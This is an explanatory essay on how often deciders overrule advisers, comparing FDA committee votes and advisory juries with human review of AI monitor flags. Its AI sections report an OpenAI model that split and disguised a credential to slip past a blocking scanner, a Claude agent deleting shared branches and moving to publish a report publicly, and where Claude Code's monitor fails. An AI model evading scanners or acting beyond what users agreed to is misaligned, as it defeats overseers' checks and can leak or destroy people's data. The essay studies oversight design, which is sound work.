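# How often deciders overrule their advisers, and what that means for AI monitor flags

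## What does it mean to follow or overrule an adviser?

In many institutions, one party gives advice and another makes the decision. A panel of outside experts votes on a new drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. A jury recommends a sentence and a judge imposes one. Hospital software warns that two medicines may interact badly, and the doctor changes the prescription or signs it anyway. AI companies now use a similar arrangement on a large scale. Automated programs monitor what AI systems do and flag anything that looks wrong, and a person decides how to respond.

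Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such decision from inside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude was working in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as an agent, running commands and handling files by itself. When it failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it moved to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate program that checks Claude's actions blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next.

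The right answer depended on facts the user was more likely to know. If the report held confidential figures, publishing it would have been a leak. If it was documentation the team meant to release that week, the block only caused a delay of a few minutes.

### Advisers, deciders and monitors

The user in this case was the *decider*, the person or body with the formal power to act. The checking program was the *adviser*, whose recommendation the decider may follow or reject. To *overrule* an adviser is to act against its recommendation or dismiss its alert. People usually say *override* when a decider dismisses an alert or a judge sets aside a jury's recommendation in a death penalty case. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations or alerts that the decider overrules.

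An *AI monitor* is an automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and raises a *flag*, a notice that something needs attention. The *reviewer* is the person who decides what to do about the flag. AI companies also have human advisers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

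Monitors differ in what they read. The one in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the commands that Claude proposes to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its engineers removed Claude's own explanations so that Claude could not talk the monitor into approving something. They also removed text returned from web pages and files, because an attacker can plant instructions there. Without this information, if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor cannot tell whether Claude looked up the ID or made it up.

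OpenAI's monitoring of its own research covers much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, including the model's actions, any available written reasoning and the full sequence of events. The sequence can matter more than any single step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried again to use a login credential after a scanner had blocked its first attempt. The model split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole string never passed through the scanner.

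A monitor's output may be a verdict, a score, a written reason, or a combination of these. Claude Code's monitor first gives a yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. It goes over the same material again, this time with written reasoning, only if the first answer is to block. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4 percent. For a study of past sessions, Anthropic instead scored harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scored 10. Someone must still decide how high a score is cause for concern, a choice already built into a verdict. If the monitor gives a written reason, the reviewer can check whether it is correct.

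Systems also differ in what they do with a flag. They may only log it for later reading, or they may notify someone, pause the work or block the action. Many blocks never reach a human. In Claude Code, the refusal goes back to Claude with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, and the monitor hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is at the keyboard, the program shuts down instead. Any override rate for human reviewers therefore covers only the flags that were not handled automatically.

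### Four outcomes of a flag

A flag is true if it marks a real problem and false otherwise. The reviewer either acts on it or dismisses it.

| | Reviewer acts on the flag | Reviewer dismisses the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **True flag** | Problem caught | Problem let through (unjustified override) |
| **False flag** | Needless interruption | No harm done (justified override) |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are true, or the top row divided by all four cells. The override rate is the right-hand column divided by all four cells. A *justified override* is one that reviewers later judge correct, based on the facts of the case.

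An override rate is of little use without a record of which flags were true and which were dismissed. If 10 of 100 flags are true, two reviewers who each dismiss 90 have the same override rate of 90 percent. But one might investigate and dismiss only the false flags, while the other dismisses flags at random and, on average, lets nine of the ten real problems through.

Precision is also easy to confuse with the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags. Anthropic's figure of 0.4 percent is a false positive rate. Converting it to precision requires the *base rate*, which is how common real problems are among all the items monitored, and real problems can be very rare. After incidents in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet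 access. A second scan, by Claude, reviewed those and identified the four incidents that the company already knew about. The first scan was deliberately broad, and a person checking its flags would have found that almost all of them were false leads.

Sorting flags into rows can be difficult. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a piece of software), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. A flag on that action is true if the user meant only the copies on their own machine, and false if they meant the shared ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. This is a good reason to let the user overrule the monitor, but also a reason to be careful with any count of justified overrides in which the person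 who overruled the flag is the only judge of the facts.

*Rubber-stamping* means accepting recommendations without a check that could have led to a different decision. The table cannot show it, because a reviewer who acts on every flag unread is counted in the same column as one who investigates each flag and finds it true. A high acceptance rate suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it. Claude Code's older system asks permission for ordinary commands whether or not anything looks wrong, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. We would need to know what the same users do when a request is dangerous to tell whether they are rubber-stamping.

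Two habits lead reviewers to opposite errors. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after exposure to many of them, especially irrelevant ones, and it produces the cases in the right-hand column. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A designer would want *calibrated deference*, which means following advice when it is likely enough to be right, given the harm each kind of error would do, and overruling it otherwise. If letting a real problem through does 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, a reviewer should act on any flag with more than a 1 percent chance of being true. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50 percent.

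### Trusting a monitor's silence

A monitor also gives a kind of advice when it raises no flag. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) distinguished two forms of trust in a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, and *reliance* is taking no precautions as long as no warning comes. Participants in Meyer's experiment partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end. The two forms are related, since a person who has seen too many false alarms may also stop trusting the system when it gives no warning.

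The four-cell table covers only compliance. Reliance concerns everything the monitor let pass. The simplest explanation for those cases is that nothing was wrong, but two others are possible.

The monitor may have missed something. Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the monitor missed 17 percent of them. The quick first pass alone had missed 6.6 percent, so the written reasoning that removed most of the false alarms also led the monitor to approve some dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

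Or the monitor may not have been running. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the research it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had a larger gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's own risk report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors, and some 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so reviewers received nothing, just as they would have if the filters had been running and had found nothing to flag.

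Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the system. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The earlier lack of flags had therefore been roughly accurate, but by luck. Anthropic still inferred that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

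### What happens if the decider does nothing

Deciders with the same formal power to overrule an adviser can find it easy or hard to do so. A doctor can often dismiss a medication alert with one click and go on with the prescription. An FDA official who wants to depart from an expert committee's public vote has to defend a reasoned decision to colleagues, the manufacturer and the press. Even if the alert and the committee were equally reliable, we would expect doctors to overrule the alert more often than officials overrule the committee.

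AI companies differ in how hard they make it to overrule a monitor. When OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. In Claude Code, sending private data to an outside destination falls into a category that the monitor should never approve. A user who wants to do it anyway must leave the monitored mode or run the command by hand. The strictest of these rules applies to OpenAI's research. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

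A rule that requires proof to overrule a flag will lower the override rate whether or not anyone's judgment improves. It protects against dismissing flags out of habit, but it also makes false flags more disruptive. A team under pressure may start pausing without looking closely, because pausing needs no proof.

### Agreement and influence

If OpenAI's leadership accepted every recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group for a year, the override rate would be zero, but an outsider could not tell from that rate whether the group was powerful. The group's arguments might have changed the leaders' minds. The group might instead have learned what the leaders would accept and recommended only that, so the leaders would have influenced the group. Or both might have read the same test results and reached the same view, in which case the leaders would have made the same decisions without the group.

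To distinguish following advice from independently agreeing with it, researchers need to know what the decider would have done without the advice. They can ask deciders to record a view before seeing the recommendation, or they can withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases. Ordinary records of votes and decisions seldom contain this kind of evidence.

The same problem arises with monitors. Anthropic drew its 52 test cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused to let the agent proceed, so a monitor's score on them partly measures how well it predicts employees' decisions. Claude Code's two passes read the same messages and commands, so they can agree while both lack a fact that this material leaves out.

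Advice can also influence a decision that goes against it. A regulator may approve a drug against its committee's vote but attach the restrictions that its worried members had asked for. A Claude Code user may take out the confidential page, then overrule the block and publish the report. A simple count would record both as cases of ignored advice.

### Why look at committees, juries and medication alerts

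The records from these older settings are long enough to compare what advisers recommended with what deciders did, and occasionally with the outcome. Reviewers of AI monitors don't have such records yet.

An expert committee resembles a safety group advising a company's leaders. It debates a small number of large questions at length, and the FDA follows its advice most of the time. Monitor flags can be far more numerous, and a reviewer may have only minutes for each. The advisory jury is a useful comparison because judge and jury sit through the same trial, so their disagreements are more likely to come from differences in judgment than in information. A monitor and its reviewer often have different evidence, as in the example of the user with the unpublished report.

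Medication alerts are the closest comparison to AI monitor flags. They are automatic and frequent, they interrupt people in the middle of other work, and doctors dismiss most of them. But a doctor has just written the order that an alert challenges and can explain it, whereas a flag challenges a choice that an AI agent made, perhaps hours into a task that the reviewer has not followed. An AI agent can also respond to being checked, as OpenAI's model did when it cut up the credential, while a drug interaction is the same whether or not software checks for it. A monitor's record with one model may therefore be a poor guide to how far a reviewer should trust it with the next.

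## How often does the US drug regulator overrule its expert committees?

Studies of votes held between 2008 and 2021 find that the FDA acted against its expert committees between 12 and 22 percent of the time. The figure depends on which votes the researchers counted and how long they waited before checking what the agency did. The agency looks stricter than its advisers one year after the votes but more lenient several years later.

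### What the committees vote on

The FDA can approve a drug without consulting anyone outside the agency. When it wants advice, it convenes an advisory committee of outside medical and scientific experts, joined by patient, community and industry representatives. Eighteen of these committees dealt with human drugs between 2010 and 2021, each in its own field, such as cancer or anesthetics. Many of the voters are temporary members, who join a particular meeting because of their expertise. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members made up half of the participants.

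The law requires committees to meet in public. A meeting usually ends with a yes-or-no vote on a question from the FDA, and members then explain their votes. The FDA may ask whether it should approve a new drug, whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or whether a drug already on sale needs a stronger warning.

The vote does not bind the FDA. According to McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, the agency can accept a recommendation, reject it or take no action on it for years. Such delays make disagreements harder to count, because researchers have to pick a date after which they treat the lack of an approval as a refusal.

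### How the answer changes with time

The fullest count is in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), which uses the minutes of 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of these meetings, and on whether to approve a new use for an existing drug at 59. Another 28 votes concerned safety measures, such as new warnings, and eight concerned whether to withdraw an accelerated approval. Most of the remaining meetings were discussions with no vote on any regulatory action.

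The researchers excluded ties, votes replaced by a later vote on the same drug, and a few FDA actions that they could not classify, which left 298 votes. By November 30, 2022, the FDA's action had matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of them, or 88 percent. The share was nearly the same for new drugs, new uses and safety measures. For withdrawals, the FDA's action matched the recommendation in six of eight votes.

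For new drugs, Daval and colleagues also checked what the FDA had done by one year after each vote. The table shows the share of votes the agency had departed from at each date.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had departed after one year | FDA had departed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
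| All votes | 30 of 215 (14%) | 25 of 207 (12%) |

The bottom row barely changes because the two rows above it move in opposite directions. When the FDA has not approved a drug within a year of a positive vote, it often approves the drug later. Of the 22 positive votes that the FDA had not followed within a year, 17 had led to approval by November 2022. After a negative vote, the FDA agrees with the committee as long as it has not approved the drug, so each later approval turns an agreement into a disagreement. Among drugs that the FDA did approve, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

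When the FDA approves a drug years after a negative vote, the company may have run another trial since, so the approval does not necessarily overrule the committee. For three cancer drugs, the committee advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving the drug or a new use for it. The agency waited for the results on pembrolizumab for a form of breast cancer, then approved that use without asking the committee about them. It approved selinexor and olaparib before the results arrived. The FDA clearly overruled its advisers on the last two, but a tally of votes and eventual approvals would treat all three alike.

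The November 2022 column also mixes votes of very different ages. By then, the FDA had had almost 13 years to depart from a vote held in early 2010, but only about one year to depart from one held in late 2021. The 33 percent figure will rise if the agency approves more of the 40 drugs that were still waiting.

Using the short window for negative votes and the long one for positive votes roughly separates overruling from delay and new evidence. That gives eight quick approvals against advice and five drugs that the FDA never approved despite a favorable vote, or 13 of 213 votes, about 6 percent. This is probably too low, since some of the later approvals after negative votes may have rested on little new evidence. Still, the FDA overrules its committees less often than the usual figures suggest.

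### Why other counts differ

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found more disagreement. They examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, and the FDA's final action went against the recommendation in 22 percent. Zhang told BioWorld, a trade publication, that she had often heard the agreement rate quoted as "more than 90%".

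In three quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by declining to approve a product that the committee had backed. Daval and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the agency more often approves against advice than refuses against it. The difference in follow-up time explains most of this conflict. Zhang and colleagues stopped following up after one year. At one year in the table above, the FDA was stricter in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 percent, which is nearly the same share. By November 2022, it was stricter in only five of 25.

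Even the one-year result is weak evidence that the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. Committees vote for new drugs more than twice as often as against them, so the agency has more chances to be stricter than its advisers than to be more lenient. After one year, it had gone against positive and negative votes at similar rates, 15 and 12 percent.

The overall gap between 22 percent and 14 percent is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues counted all of the FDA's committees, including those on medical devices, whereas Daval and colleagues counted only drugs. The studies also cover different periods. Agreement in the drug study was lowest in 2014, when the FDA followed 19 of 26 votes, and that year carries more weight in Zhang and colleagues' shorter study. Daval and colleagues also cite a study that found 28 percent disagreement on new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

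Chaudhry and colleagues looked at 88 drug meetings from 2017 to 2021 and found that the FDA followed the committee's recommendation within 12 months in 75 of them, or 85 percent. They counted three tied votes as disagreements, though a tied committee makes no recommendation. Without the ties, the agency followed 75 of 85 votes, or 88 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often after split votes, and when the vote concerned a product's safety rather than a new approval. They found no link between disagreement and media coverage, statements by public speakers or committee members' conflicts of interest. A split vote gives the agency less reason to defer, because many of the experts share whichever view it takes. In 2018, for example, a committee backed the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, and the FDA never approved it. In a simple override rate,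 that decision counts as much as one against a unanimous committee.

### The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its committee had voted almost unanimously against it. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members had serious concerns about both efficacy and safety. Neither a split vote nor new evidence gathered over many years can explain this disagreement.

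Forrest and colleagues count the decision among several that contributed to a decline in public trust in the FDA. Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, and Jerry Avorn published an opinion piece in the *New York Times* headlined "The FDA Has Reached a New Low". A congressional inquiry found that the approval followed an "atypical" and "substantially abbreviated review process" and that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer. Forrest and colleagues also cite the 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The head of the FDA's drug center approved it despite a negative committee vote, overruling her own scientific reviewers. She had cited concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances.

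These findings concern how the FDA reached its decisions. They give strong grounds for distrusting the aducanumab approval, but an agency can follow a bad process and still approve a useful drug. To know whether overruling was justified, researchers would have to compare how drugs approved against advice and drugs approved on advice later performed, and the three vote counts do not include that comparison.

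Forrest and colleagues describe work by Carpenter and others that used the method on a related question. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to receive serious warnings later or to leave the market for safety reasons. A similar comparison for overruled votes would have few cases, since Daval and colleagues found only 20 new drugs in 12 years that the FDA had approved after a negative vote that no later vote replaced.

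### Fewer meetings and more disagreement since 2025

The FDA went against three of the seven committee votes it received in 2025, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That is 43 percent, up from 16 percent between 2020 and 2024. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

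Seven votes are too few to show that the FDA's rate changed. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16 percent, the FDA would still have gone against three or more of seven votes about 9 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval around three in seven runs from roughly 10 to 82 percent. If the FDA had followed one more vote, the rate would have dropped from 43 to 29 percent.

The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Jefferies found an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, before the drop to seven. The two counts differ for 2020, when Jefferies found only five meetings, but both show a decline. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he was considering ending committee meetings on individual drugs. BioSpace quotes him as saying, "I don't think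 they're needed." He later appeared to soften his position, and he left the agency in November. Jefferies found no new meetings in the last months of the year.

Committees met again in 2026. In June, one unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The most disputed votes came in July and concerned peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for many unproven uses. The FDA asked its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee whether pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients should be allowed to use seven peptides.

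The FDA's own scientists recommended against all seven peptides. The agency had barred four of them three years earlier over safety concerns, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). The committee still backed six, most of them by margins of two or three votes, and rejected the seventh, emideltide, by seven to six. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called a vote against the staff's advice "highly unusual".

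To follow the committee formally, the FDA has to write a new rule, which McDermott expected to take until 2027 or longer. The agency was still working on it in late October, so it had neither accepted nor overruled the recommendation. On October 28 its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, announced that it did not intend to act against pharmacies that make the six peptides under certain conditions. Steinzor (2026), in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, points out that the notice came from the office of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., not from the FDA. The peptides' legal status has not changed, as NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026) explains, and the consumer group Public Citizen objected that Kennedy had bypassed the usual rulemaking.

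All seven votes might count as followed, since the policy covers the six peptides the committee backed and leaves out the one it rejected. But Kennedy had supported peptides well before the vote and had announced in February that the government would reconsider its restrictions. Critics also dispute the committee's independence. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that includes pharmacy organizations, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the vote. It argues that the government broke federal law when it reconstituted the committee and points to apparent conflicts of interest among the new members.

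Even so, the committee probably had some influence. Kennedy had confirmed in April that 12 peptides, including emideltide, were coming off the FDA's list of substances with significant safety risks. Emideltide fell one vote short of a majority on the committee, and the October policy left it out, which suggests that a decider who favored wider access still accepted a narrow "no". Some members had also made their support conditional on safeguards such as authorized ingredient sources and reporting of side effects, and the policy requires traceable ingredients and safety reports.

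### Why the agency and its committees usually agree

Daval and colleagues suggest three reasons why the FDA and its advisers agree so often. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may anticipate what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organize the committee in a way that favors the decision it wants.

Some evidence suggests that committee votes influence the FDA's decisions. Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of influences on FDA approvals and found only one designed to estimate the effect of committee votes. In that study, Lavertu and Weimer analyzed decisions from 1997 to 2006 and accounted for the FDA's choice of which products to send to a committee. The FDA was more likely to approve a product, and approved it faster, when a larger share of committee members voted for approval. But the FDA and its committees saw the same trial results, which could also explain why they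 agreed, and a statistical model can only partly adjust for this.

Daval and colleagues found six drugs that a committee first voted against and later voted for. The FDA approved all six after the second vote. This pattern is also hard to interpret, because the FDA may have been waiting for its advisers to change their minds, or new data may have convinced both the agency and its advisers.

The second explanation, anticipation, is hard to test because committee members often know what the agency's staff think. At the peptide meeting, FDA scientists presented their recommendation on each substance before the committee voted. If committees normally side with the staff, as the surprise at the peptide votes suggests, some of the agreement between committees and the FDA comes from the agency's influence on its advisers.

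The FDA could also steer a committee through its choice of temporary members, who join for a single subject. Chaudhry and colleagues compared temporary and permanent members at the same 88 meetings. The FDA's action matched the majority view of the temporary members in 87.5 percent of cases and that of the permanent members in 80.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the agency uses temporary members to get the votes it wants, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

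The FDA may also influence votes through wording, since it writes the questions. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations that members of the cancer drug committee gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described the choice as difficult in 9.3 percent of the explanations. One said it had been "51-49 in my head". Members had an estimated 4 percent chance of reporting difficulty when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug. The chance was about five percentage points higher when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 15 points higher when it asked whether to keep or withdraw an approved use.

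One member believed that the drug worked and that the FDA should approve it, but was unhappy at having to vote on a question about benefits and risks instead. So the wording of a question can make members' votes differ from their views. But Greenberg and colleagues did not test whether a different question would have changed any result, and only seven of the 92 difficult votes involved a complaint about the phrasing.

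The agency chooses when to consult a committee. Around 2010, more than half of newly approved drugs had gone before one, but by 2021 only 6 percent had. Forrest and colleagues warn that this selection may explain some of the measured agreement between the agency and its committees. An agency that avoids committees when it expects unwelcome advice will appear to follow nearly all the advice it receives. The leaders of an AI company could create the same impression by choosing which models their safety group reviews.

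Selection can also make disagreement more common. Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA often consults committees when it is uncertain or when the political stakes are high, and we would expect more disagreement in those cases than in routine ones. The long-term record does not settle which effect is larger. Daval and colleagues found that agreement stayed roughly level while the number of meetings fell by more than half. If the FDA had mainly been dropping meetings where it expected disagreement, agreement should have risen, unless it was also dropping the easy ones.

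The evidence that the FDA asks selectively is stronger for second meetings. Its vaccine committee once declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorized it without reconvening the committee. It often does the same with drugs. Of the 66 negative votes on new drugs from 2010 to 2021, 26 preceded an eventual approval. The FDA went back to the committee in six of these cases and won a favorable vote each time, so those six count as following advice in the final tally. It held no second vote in the other 20, which count as overruling advice. With the same drugs approved, the measured rate of approval against advice would have been 39 percent instead of 33 if the FDA had never gone back, and zero if it had gone back all 26 times and won every vote.

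## How often do judges overrule advisory juries?

Studies of South Korean jury trials held between 2008 and 2016 find that judges overruled between 7 and 9 percent of verdicts, usually to convict someone the jury wanted to acquit. In American death penalty cases, Alabama's judges overrode juries mainly to impose death sentences, while Florida's eventually did so only to spare the defendant's life. The American records include overrides but not the recommendations that judges followed, so they don't give an override rate.

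### Jury trials in South Korea

South Korea introduced jury trials for serious crimes in 2008 to make its courts more democratic. Its constitution guarantees trial by qualified judges, so the jury's verdict is only advisory, as Eum explains in *Citizen Participatory Trials in South Korea*. A judge who departs from the verdict must explain why. Seven jurors hear most cases, and nine hear those that could end in a death sentence or life imprisonment. The defendant decides whether to have a jury, whereas the FDA usually decides for itself when to consult a committee. A court can refuse a jury trial, for example when the victim of a sexual offense objects.

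*Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) covers every jury trial from the first three years. Judge and jury agreed in 91.4 percent of them, convicting in 70.3 percent and acquitting in 21.1 percent. In another 7.4 percent, the jury voted to acquit and the judge convicted. The reverse happened in 1.2 percent.

Judges overruled acquittals much more often than convictions. Juries voted to acquit in 28.5 percent of trials, and judges overruled about 26 percent of those acquittals but fewer than 2 percent of convictions.

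Kim and colleagues found no systematic effect of the complexity or strength of the evidence on how often judges and juries agreed. If jurors' trouble understanding difficult evidence were the main reason for disagreement, we would expect more disagreement in complicated trials. Judges were more likely than juries to convict at every level of evidence, which suggests that they required less proof, but we can't tell from this whether judges or juries were right more often.

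Official figures for a longer period show slightly more agreement. Judges followed 93.1 percent of jury verdicts between 2008 and 2016, with 87.5 percent in 2008 and 92.5 percent in 2016. Shin Jong-cheol (신종철, 2017) reported these figures on the legal news site LawFact, using data that the Supreme Court gave to a lawmaker.

Courts varied a good deal around that average. Judges in Cheongju followed the jury in all 66 of their cases, which the lawmaker called encouraging. Judges in Daejeon followed 137 of 161 verdicts, or 85.1 percent. At the national rate, Daejeon would have had about 11 disagreements instead of 24, a gap too large to explain by chance. Its judges may have been less deferential, or its cases harder. Cheongju's record is equally ambiguous, because judges who never looked critically at a verdict would also have agreed with every jury.

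The official statistics also give some reason to doubt the 26 percent figure for overruled acquittals. Judges acquitted in 22 percent of the trials that Kim and colleagues studied. For homicide, robbery and assault, Blue Roof Politics' *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders* gives an acquittal rate of only 8 percent in jury trials. If judges disagreed with juries in those cases at the national rate, and in the same direction as in the early trials, they overruled nearly half of the juries' acquittals. This calculation is rough, but it shows that judges can have a high overall rate of agreement with juries and still often overrule the less common verdict.

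### How often would judges and juries agree anyway?

The best-known evidence comes from American trials in which the jury's verdict was binding. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had tried in the 1950s. The judges would have reached the same verdict in 78 percent of them. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2005 with more than 300 newer trials in four places and found about the same rate of agreement.

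| | South Korea, Kim and colleagues | United States, Kalven and Zeisel |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 70.3% | 64% |
| Both acquit | 21.1% | 14% |
| Jury acquits, judge convicts | 7.4% | 19% |
| Jury convicts, judge acquits | 1.2% | 3% |
| Share of jury acquittals the judge rejects | 26% | 58% |
| Share of jury convictions the judge rejects | 2% | 4% |

The judges' decisions in the American column are hypothetical. Kalven and Zeisel counted each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction.

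These judges weren't deferring to anyone, and their opinions had no effect on the outcome. So most of the agreement in Korea could have arisen simply because judges and jurors heard the same evidence. Drug approvals differ from criminal verdicts, but the FDA's 78 to 88 percent agreement with its committees is similarly weak evidence of deference.

Korean judges agreed with juries more often than American judges did, and conviction rates don't explain the difference. If judges and juries had convicted at their actual rates but chosen defendants at random, they would have agreed 62 percent of the time in Korea and 61 percent in the United States. Deference to the jury could explain some of the remaining gap. Korean judges had to explain any departure from the jury's verdict, and their own verdicts took effect, whereas an American judge could say "I would have convicted" without sending anyone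 to prison.

But the two samples were taken half a century apart, under different laws, and different kinds of cases reached a jury. If Korean judges overruled nearly half of acquittals, as the rough calculation above suggests, their rate was much closer to the American judges' 58 percent. In a firmer test, Korean judges would record their own verdict before learning the jury's.

### When the judges advise the jury

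Korean judges can also influence the advice they receive. Jurors who agree unanimously can deliver their verdict without hearing the judges' opinions, although a majority of them may ask to hear them. If the jurors are split, the law requires them to hear the judges before deciding by majority vote. The Supreme Court of Korea says that jurors at this stage consider the judge's assessment of the evidence and then reconsider their decision. Judges may therefore have helped to produce some of the verdicts they follow.

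*사건유형과 쟁점에 따른 배심원과 법원의 판단* (roughly, "Decisions of jurors and courts by type of case and issue") examined 160 Korean judgments from 2008 to 2022 in which the court had departed from the jury. On most kinds of issue, the overruled juries were more often unanimous than split. The FDA, by contrast, disagreed with its committees more often after split votes. Split Korean juries may have moved toward the judges' view during deliberation, so that some disagreements were never recorded. Or most Korean verdicts may be unanimous, in which case most overruled verdicts would be too. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how many unanimous and split verdicts judges followed.

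Sexual offense cases were an exception, in which judges overruled more split juries than unanimous ones. Murder cases made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of all jury trials, and assaults made up a larger share. The study raises the possibility that the likely sentence affected how jurors and judges decided.

A split jury sometimes still disagrees with the judges after hearing their views. In June 2026, a Seoul court acquitted a bus driver over a passenger's death although the jurors had voted four to three to convict, according to Kim Eun-jin (김은진, 2026), in *Bus Driver Acquitted in Jury Trial Over Passenger's Fatal Accident*. The same month, a court in Suwon followed another four-to-three vote and convicted a former provincial vice governor, Lee Hwa-young, of perjury. Lee's lawyers plan to argue on appeal that majority verdicts violate the presumption of innocence, according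 to NewsTomato's *(단독)이화영 측, '술파티 의혹' 2심서 국민참여재판법 '위헌성' 다툰다* (2026).

Trials without juries offer some evidence about what Korean judges would do without advice. From 2008 to 2017, judges acquitted in 18 percent of sexual offense cases with a jury and 2.4 percent of those without one, according to Blue Roof Politics. Juries may well have persuaded judges to acquit. But the two groups of cases probably differ, because defendants who expect a sympathetic jury are more likely to ask for one, and defendants who plan to confess have less reason to.

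Prosecutors appealed 48.6 percent of jury trials between 2008 and 2019, compared with 28.6 percent of ordinary trials, as Cho reports in *So Byeong-cheol*. These figures include trials where judge and jury agreed, so they don't show whether judges were right to overrule juries.

*Judge-Jury Interaction in Deliberation* (Lee and Woo, 2016) describes a Korean committee's proposal to make it harder for judges to depart from jury verdicts by making the verdicts binding in practice. Verdicts were still advisory in 2026.

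### Overriding juries in American death penalty cases

In an American capital trial, a jury that finds the defendant guilty then hears evidence about the sentence. Most states with the death penalty made the jury's choice of sentence binding. Alabama, Florida, Delaware and, until 2002, Indiana let the judge override it, whether the jury had chosen life or death.

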